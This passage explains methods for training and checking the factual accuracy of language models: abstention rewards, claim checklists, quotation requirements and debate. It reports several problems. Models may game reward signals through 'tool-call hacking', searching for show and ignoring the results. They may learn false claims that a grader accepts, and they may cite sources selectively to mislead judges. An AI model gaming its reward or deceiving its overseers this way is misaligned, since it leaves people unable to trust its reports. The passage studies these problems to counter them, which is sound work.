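This is positive if p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, a model loses 3 points for an error. A model that is 80% sure of the year of Thorsnes's patent gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by giving it, and a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With a threshold of 90%, a model loses 9 points for an error. *Only Say What You Know* derives the same rule for any pair of values. If a correct claim gains u and an incorrect one loses v, a writer should make the claim when its probability of being right exceeds v/(u + v).

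The rule holds only if training preserves the size of the penalty, which group relative policy optimization does not. Suppose two of four answers are "I don't know" and the other two give the same year. Those two receive an advantage of +1 if the year is right and −1 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 3 points or 99. Training then favors guessing above 50% confidence, whatever threshold the developer intended. The Meta team's version keeps the intended threshold because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

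### Why the trained model still answers

Binary RAR gives one point for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". By that reward alone, answering would never be better than abstaining, and a model could earn full marks by declining every question. The penalty for drift explains why it doesn't. In theory, the best possible model under the combined objective has these probabilities:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ C

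C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula reduces the probability of wrong answers almost to zero. Correct answers and admissions of ignorance earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves the ratio between them.

Suppose the original model names the right year for the patent 45% of the time, names a wrong year 50% of the time, and says "I don't know" 5% of the time. If training removed the wrong answers and kept the other two responses in the same proportion, the new model would name the right year 90% of the time and say "I don't know" 10% of the time. On a question that the original model gets wrong 95% of the time and otherwise answers with "I don't know", the new model would always say "I don't know". It would therefore say so mostly on questions that the original model usually got wrong. Actual training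 fell well short of this ideal, since 26.8% of PopQA answers were still wrong.

This also shows that the original model must sometimes say "I don't know", because otherwise training has nothing to amplify. Chen and colleagues note that Qwen3 had learned to express uncertainty before they trained it further.

### Checklists prepared before training

Both rewards rely on documents and a large checking model during training. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, gathered the evidence before training instead. Their framework, KLCF, first has the untrained model answer each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, and a language model compares them with a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of about eleven facts per question.

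The supported and refuted claims also serve as training examples for a second model that estimates, without consulting sources, whether other claims on similar subjects are true. For the 14-billion-parameter version, this second model correctly classified 83% of new claims in a test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims.

During training, a third model marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The factual part of the reward combines three scores:

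recall = consistent items ÷ all items

precision = consistent items ÷ (consistent + contradicted items)

truthfulness = average estimated probability that the answer's claims are true

In the paper's preferred setting, truthfulness counts for half and the other two scores for a quarter each. If an answer agrees with six of eleven items, contradicts one and has an average truthfulness of 0.8, it scores 0.25 × 6/11 + 0.25 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.75. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

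Padding an answer about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law would not raise recall, because those facts would not be on the checklist. The checklist also rewards the model for including relevant facts, which a reward for precision alone does not. The table compares the method with rewards based on FActScore, all applied to the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall at 32 | LongFact F1 at 64 | *FACTORY* F1 at 64 |
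|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| KLCF | 55.7% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

KLCF did clearly better than a reward for precision alone, but only slightly better than one that also counts claims. Li and colleagues did not compare it with Binary RAR or Meta's three-part reward. KLCF had a larger advantage in speed, taking 212 seconds per training step compared with 1,141 for the FActScore reward, though it first needed about 20 hours of preparation.

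The preparation also limits what the model can learn. A fact can appear on the checklist only if at least one of the eight answers contains it and Wikipedia confirms it. The truthfulness model was not trained on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted. For the 14-billion-parameter model, these made up 17% of all extracted claims, more than four times as many as the refuted ones. Claims about someone like Thorsnes would mostly fall into this group.

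Li and colleagues' tests also show that a high win rate is weak evidence of accuracy. In one run, they trained a model that had no previous chat training, using only the checklist scores. Its precision on LongFact fell from 68.5% to 67.2%, yet GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers 95% of the time. The new answers covered more, and the judge's instructions mentioned comprehensiveness as well as factuality. A relevance term like the one in Meta's reward can stop a model from ignoring the question, but it could also reward longer answers.

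### Marking the unreliable steps

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, describes calibration-aware generation, which uses a grader to label training examples rather than to supply a reward. It applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step gets the label "reliable" if the share of its claims that are supported is above a cutoff. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. The researchers train the model to reproduce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

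A model trained this way labels its own reasoning as it writes, without searching. For example, it might recall that Thorsnes patented a crate and mark that step as reliable, then guess at a medal, mark the guess as unreliable, and leave the medal out of the answer. This lets it withhold individual claims. Methods that decline the whole question did badly on long answers because they would discard a biography's ten solid facts along with its three doubtful ones.

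Cutoffs of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. By the rule for abstaining, 0.4 is the right cutoff for a reader who considers an error two thirds as bad as a correct claim is good. A reader who needs medical or legal facts would presumably want a higher cutoff, which would make the answers shorter.

The researchers also trained the same models with a VeriScore reward like Meta's and with Binary RAR. They used VeriScore with GPT-5 to grade all the answers on five test sets.

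| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |

Calibration-aware generation had the highest precision with both models, though Qwen3-8B lost some recall. It recovered part of that loss in a second stage, where it wrote its own answers and learned to match the word-by-word probabilities of a larger model that had already been trained this way. Recall rose to 76.8%, with precision at 69.7%. After both stages, Qwen3-8B's answers were 63% shorter than the original model's, so much of what it left out was probably filler or unsupported.

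The labels themselves contributed to the improvement. For Qwen3-14B, the full method raised the average F1 score from 67.5 to 73.1, while training on the rewritten answers without labels in the reasoning raised it only to 69.7. When the researchers switched labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, so the model was using the labels to decide what to include.

### Do the gains survive a different grader?

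Surprisingly, the two older methods barely changed precision in that comparison, although both had produced large gains in their original tests. In Meta's own tests, Llama-3.1-8B's average precision on these five test sets rose from 42.0% to 65.8%, but in the later comparison the VeriScore reward raised it only from 62.9% to 63.0%. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2% in the original study, but in the later comparison precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

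The later training run of Binary RAR seems not to have produced the same behaviour as the original, perhaps because of different data or settings. In the original study, the number of claims fell by more than half. In the later test, neither precision nor recall on biographies changed much, so the number of claims cannot have changed much either. A team testing its own method also has less reason to tune the alternatives carefully. A stricter or better grader could also make a gain disappear if the model had only learned to score well with the old one, but that probably isn't the main explanation here.

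The two studies' starting points for Llama-3.1-8B are hard to compare. The later team had first taught the model to write out its reasoning, and GPT-5 may accept more claims than the original VeriScore models do. On the hardest *FACTORY* questions, the untrained model's precision was 22.2% in one study and 58.9% in the other.

A grader's error rate can also change during training, as the judge's did in Zhou's experiments, which makes a measured gain hard to interpret. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The 45.0% measured before Meta's training would then correspond to a true precision of 50%, since 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. If these rates stayed the same, the 68.1% measured afterwards would correspond to a true precision of 83%, a gain of 33 points. But if the model had learned to write false claims that the grader accepts 55% of the time, the same 68.1%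 would correspond to a true precision of only 52%, a gain of about 2 points.

The studies guard against this to different degrees. The Meta team used different language models for the training and test versions of VeriScore, but both versions split answers into claims, search for evidence and verify the claims in the same way, so they could make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B both to label their training claims and to grade the final answers, and for two of their four test sets the evidence came from the same copy of Wikipedia as in training. Chen and colleagues changed more between training and testing. They trained against contradictions found by Qwen3-32B, then tested whether GPT-4.1-mini found support for claims that GPT-4.1 had extracted.

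The short questions offer the best evidence of a real improvement because they have known answers. On GPQA, a program compares the chosen option with the answer key, so persuasive writing cannot affect the score. The share of wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. Most of this drop came from the model abstaining, and correct answers also fell, from about 49% to 44%.

Long answers have no answer key, so the only comparable test is to have people check them. The Meta team acknowledges that it did not do this and calls the cost prohibitive, citing Min and colleagues' figure of $4 per answer. At that rate, checking all roughly 1,800 test answers from one model would cost about $7,000. But checking a random sample of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after would cost $800, which is little compared with the cost of a training run that used 72 Nvidia H100 processors.

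## Requiring the writer to supply the evidence

People could check more answers by hand if they did not have to find the evidence themselves. A developer can require the writer to attach a source to every claim or, better still, an exact quotation. The checker then only has to confirm that the quotation exists and supports the claim.

### Checking one quotation

A writer who claims that Edda Thorsnes patented a folding herring crate in 1903 might link to an online patent register and quote this entry: "E. Thorsnes, Bergen. Collapsible crate for herring. Granted 14 May 1903."

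A program opens the link and looks for the exact quotation. This takes about a second and catches an invented page or quotation. A person or a language model then compares the quotation with the claim. The year matches, and "collapsible crate" means the same thing as "folding crate", but the register gives only an initial, so the patent could belong to someone else, such as an Erik Thorsnes. The checker can send the claim back and ask for a second quotation that identifies "E. Thorsnes". The checker also has to decide whether the register is reliable, and whether anything near the entry changes its meaning, such as a note that the office later withdrew the patent.

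With the invented times used earlier for the cost of checking, the saving looks like this:

| Task | Checker finds the evidence | Writer supplies a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 3 minutes | 0 |
| Reading | 4 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Judging | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One claim | 9 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 claims | 270 minutes | 75 minutes |

Requiring the writer to supply the evidence shifts the searching and most of the reading from the checker to the writer. This is usually worthwhile, because a language model can search in seconds and one writer's search can serve many readers. A link without a quotation saves less work for the checker, who still has to find the right passage.

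The requirement also means that a claim without a quotation fails at once, even if it is true. A writer who invents a medal can no longer leave the checker to search for a source that doesn't exist.

The checker saves time only by trusting the writer's choice of evidence. A checker who wants to know whether other sources contradict the register still has to search for them, and the claim then takes about as long to check as it would if the writer had supplied no evidence.

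### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two systems from the early 2020s established this approach. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations from pages. When it stopped browsing, it received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer from them.

The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers. They used the comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The strongest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the second model rated highest.

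The quotations were meant to spare raters what Nakano and colleagues call "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The researchers removed the citations for the Reddit comparison, so we can learn little from it about the value of evidence. Neither figure measures accuracy alone, because raters also considered how clear and useful the answers were.

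Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, measured support more directly. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, sends the question to Google, reads the pages it finds, and writes an answer followed by a page title and one quotation. After brief initial training, the model copied passages perfectly only about 75% of the time. The researchers therefore added a program that prevents invented quotations by allowing only words that continue a real passage whenever the model is quoting.

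Raters then passed an answer only if it was a reasonable reply to the question and the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true.

| Answers | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GopherCite, answering every question | 80% | 67% |
| GopherCite, answering about 70% of questions | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Reference answers with a paragraph from Wikipedia | 84% | Not tested |

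The tests used only 115 short questions and 121 requests for explanations, so the results for answering every question could be off by six or seven points.

The researchers used a model that predicted raters' preferences to score GopherCite's answers. If the best answer scored below a threshold, GopherCite replied "I don't know". Out of 100 short questions, the system would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answered all of them. If it answered only 70 and got 90% right, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. Declining the other 30 would remove 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does, as with the penalties for guessing described earlier.

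### Links that lead nowhere

Search assistants now routinely attach links to their answers, but these links don't guarantee that the passage exists, as GopherCite does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave when asked research questions. Two of the ten were research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports.

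The researchers counted a link as invented if the page did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of it. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were invented, and up to 6.6% led to pages that had gone offline. The researchers call their rates of invention lower bounds, but the archive does not save every page, so some of the links they counted as invented may once have worked.

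The research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other systems. But the agents' rate mostly reflects one agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of those it supplied. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, about the same as the best of the simpler systems.

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, mainly because websites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds. About 7.5% of its final links did not work.

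### Links that do not support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also put 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented. The study then split the answers into claims and used language models to compare each claim with the pages the search had returned.

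The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system and the setting. A citation elsewhere in the answer supported some of the other claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by a page that the assistant had found but not cited. A reader would have to search for that page again, which citations are supposed to make unnecessary.

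No page the search returned supported the remaining claims, at least 15% to 20% of the total. For ChatGPT, a judge model rated the factual accuracy of these claims at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. A missing source is therefore a useful warning sign, although many claims without one may still be true.

The worst results come from *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025), an audit of nine search assistants and research agents using 303 questions. About half were slanted debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in various fields. The table shows the results for five research modes and for GPT-5 with ordinary search. The figures for statements that no listed source supports cover only relevant statements, not introductions and other filler.

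| System | Citations per statement | Citations that support their statement | Statements that no listed source supports | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 1.4 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 0.8 | 72.3% | 74.6% | 66.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% | 14.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.2 | 58.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
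| GPT-5 with search | 0.4 | 31.4% | 58.9% | 51.7% |

GPT-5's research mode did far better than the others, so poor support was avoidable even in 2025. YouChat listed 57 sources per answer, the most of any system, but cited only a third of them. A reader who sees a long list of sources may reasonably assume the answer draws on all of them.

The highest figures are hard to believe. A Perplexity answer had about 30 statements, of which the judge considered about seven relevant. If 97.5% of these had no support, only about one answer in six would contain a relevant, supported statement. Yet each answer had about six citations, and 58% of citations supposedly supported their statement, so most of the accurate citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements. Venkit and colleagues also relied on a judge model whose verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts, and they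 could not retrieve about 15% of the pages, which may have held some of the missing support.

Other researchers have found much lower rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study in which Xu and colleagues classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. The studies differ in their questions, the claims counted and the pages searched for support, so averaging their results makes little sense.

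Better searching alone would not remove unsupported claims. In one of the four tests Cheng and colleagues describe, the model has to base a long answer on a document it is given. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%.

### Searches made for show

A model can also find good evidence and ignore it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking, and trace it to the way developers train research agents. The usual reward has two parts:

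reward = λ × correct format + (1 − λ) × correct answer

The format part checks whether the model called its search tool properly. A model that remembers that Bergen is a port can earn the full reward by running any search, ignoring the results and answering from memory. If this habit carries over to questions about Thorsnes, the model will search for her and then write what it would have written without searching.

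Ma and colleagues describe two signs of the problem: the model uses the same tool repeatedly, whatever the question, and its reasoning and answer stay the same when the search results change meaningfully.

Their remedy gives every search result an identification number. After each search, the model has to state whether the results were helpful and cite the numbers of those it will use. It gains a point if the statement is in the right form and the numbers exist, and loses a point otherwise. On its own, this would be easy to exploit, since a model could cite a valid number at random. The training procedure therefore also tests whether the evidence made a difference. When the model has called a result helpful, a program degrades the supporting evidence and asks again:

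reward = q − q′

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to "helpful" with the original evidence, and q′ is the probability with the degraded evidence. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the content did not affect the model's judgment, and the reward is 0. Another reward depends on whether the final answer agrees with the cited evidence.

Ma and colleagues report that this training reduces tool-call hacking. However, it teaches a model to depend on its evidence, not to choose good evidence, so a model that passes the test could still rely on a planted page about Thorsnes.

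The study of real conversations also suggests that searching more does not guarantee better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5.3 searched on 140 of the same prompts. For the prompts on which each model searched, Amani and colleagues compared its answers with those it gave when it could not search. Searching raised GPT-5.3's factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. Claude may have relied on poor pages, so the drop doesn't show that it ignored what it found.

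### Real quotations, false answers

When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, its answer was "wings", with a quotation from a page about the drink's slogan, "gives you wings". Another of its answers was that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, with a quotation from a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were genuine, and raters accepted both answers as supported.

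These questions come from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. WebGPT's answers to the same collection were true and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues had told their raters to value trustworthy sources, while GopherCite accepted any page that Google returned. Those instructions probably helped WebGPT, but the two systems also differed in other ways. WebGPT still cited a page claiming that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

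The checker could judge the source as well as the quotation, but this takes time. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions to four AI search engines, whose answers cited an average of 7 to 15 sources each. At two minutes per source, a reader would need roughly 15 to 30 minutes to assess the sources for one answer. The background information about media outlets described earlier could save some of that time for well-known websites.

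Citations can also persuade people who never open them. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's citations make its answers look more authoritative and could lead users to over-rely on it, much as an expert's name swayed the judges described earlier. People notice bad evidence when checking it is their job. In one of GopherCite's control tests, raters saw correct answers, each paired with a random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia page, and accepted only 3.5% of the pairs. Ordinary readers have less reason to look, so it would be safer for a developer to check the evidence before the answer reaches them.

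### An opponent who quotes back

Selective quotation is harder to detect because the source can be reliable and the quotation exact. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they do not fairly represent the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Both teams suggest debate as a remedy.

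Suppose two debaters can read a scan of the Bergen ledger but the judge cannot. They are debating whether Thorsnes paid a fine in 1899. The first debater quotes a March entry, "E. Thorsnes, four kroner, obstruction of quay." The second quotes an April entry, "Thorsnes fine cancelled on appeal." A program confirms that both quotations are exact. The judge can now see, without reading the ledger, that the first quotation was misleading. A single adviser arguing that Thorsnes paid would have had no reason to mention the second entry.

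*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested this arrangement with questions about stories that the judges could not read. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether right or wrong. Judges were more accurate with two human debaters than with one human consultant. The consultants quoted more of the story relative to the length of their arguments, yet dishonest ones often deceived the judges. Quotations alone were not enough, and judges benefited from hearing an equally well-informed opponent.

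AI debaters did not produce the same benefit. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% with a single AI consultant, not a significant difference. Both figures were between those for human consultancy and human debate. The AI debaters quoted less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

These models date from 2023. Current ones should quote much better, but they should also be better at defending wrong answers. Judges saw through the dishonest AI consultants relatively often because the models argued poorly for false answers, so a single adviser would become more dangerous as models got better at this.

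The accuracy of people who read the whole text is a rough upper limit for debate. On difficult questions about stories, people with unlimited reading time were right 89% of the time. Fewer than half of readers with only 45 seconds had answered each question correctly.

A later experiment used claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions, instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged each claim before and after reading either an AI debate or a single AI adviser's arguments. Debate led to more accurate judgments among both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. The table shows results for the mainstream group as shares of all its judgments.

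| | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 55.6% | 40.5% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8.6% | 22.9% |

About 64% of this group's initial judgments were correct in both conditions. People abandoned 36% of these correct judgments with a single adviser (22.9 ÷ 63.4) and 13% with debate (8.6 ÷ 64.2). Much of debate's benefit for this group came from protecting people against a persuasive but wrong adviser, which is the main danger with selective quotation.

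For factual answers, a developer could give the opponent a search engine and reward it for finding evidence against the writer's claims. The checker would then read two short quotations instead of searching for contrary evidence. AgentsCourt, a system of this general kind described by You and colleagues, has AI agents argue as plaintiff and defendant before a model decides a legal case. This works only if the opponent is good at searching. If it misses the April entry in the ledger, the checker will probably accept the misleading quotation, and with more confidence because nobody objected.

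### Truths with nothing to quote

GopherCite's false answer about Red Bull came from the requirement to quote a source as well as from a bad choice of source. Hardly anyone would bother to write that the drink does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to support the true answer and may instead give a false one that a page appears to confirm.

Menick and colleagues give two other examples. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a writer would have to list every president's occupations. No quotation could support the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", unless somebody had already counted.

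An opponent can help with the first claim. The judge accepts it provisionally, and the opponent wins by naming one president who did AI research. This works well because presidents' careers are thoroughly documented. But if the claim is that the harbour office never fined Thorsnes, an opponent with only a search engine could not find the ledger entry that refutes it. For the claim about plants, the writer could supply a short program that counts the articles, and the checker could run it.

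The visitor to the Bergen archive could meet the requirement by attaching a photograph of the ledger page. A writer who remembers the entry but has no photograph could still mention the fine and mark it "no source available", so the reader would know which sentence to doubt. In training, a developer would still have to choose between a support rule and a contradiction rule for claims with this label.
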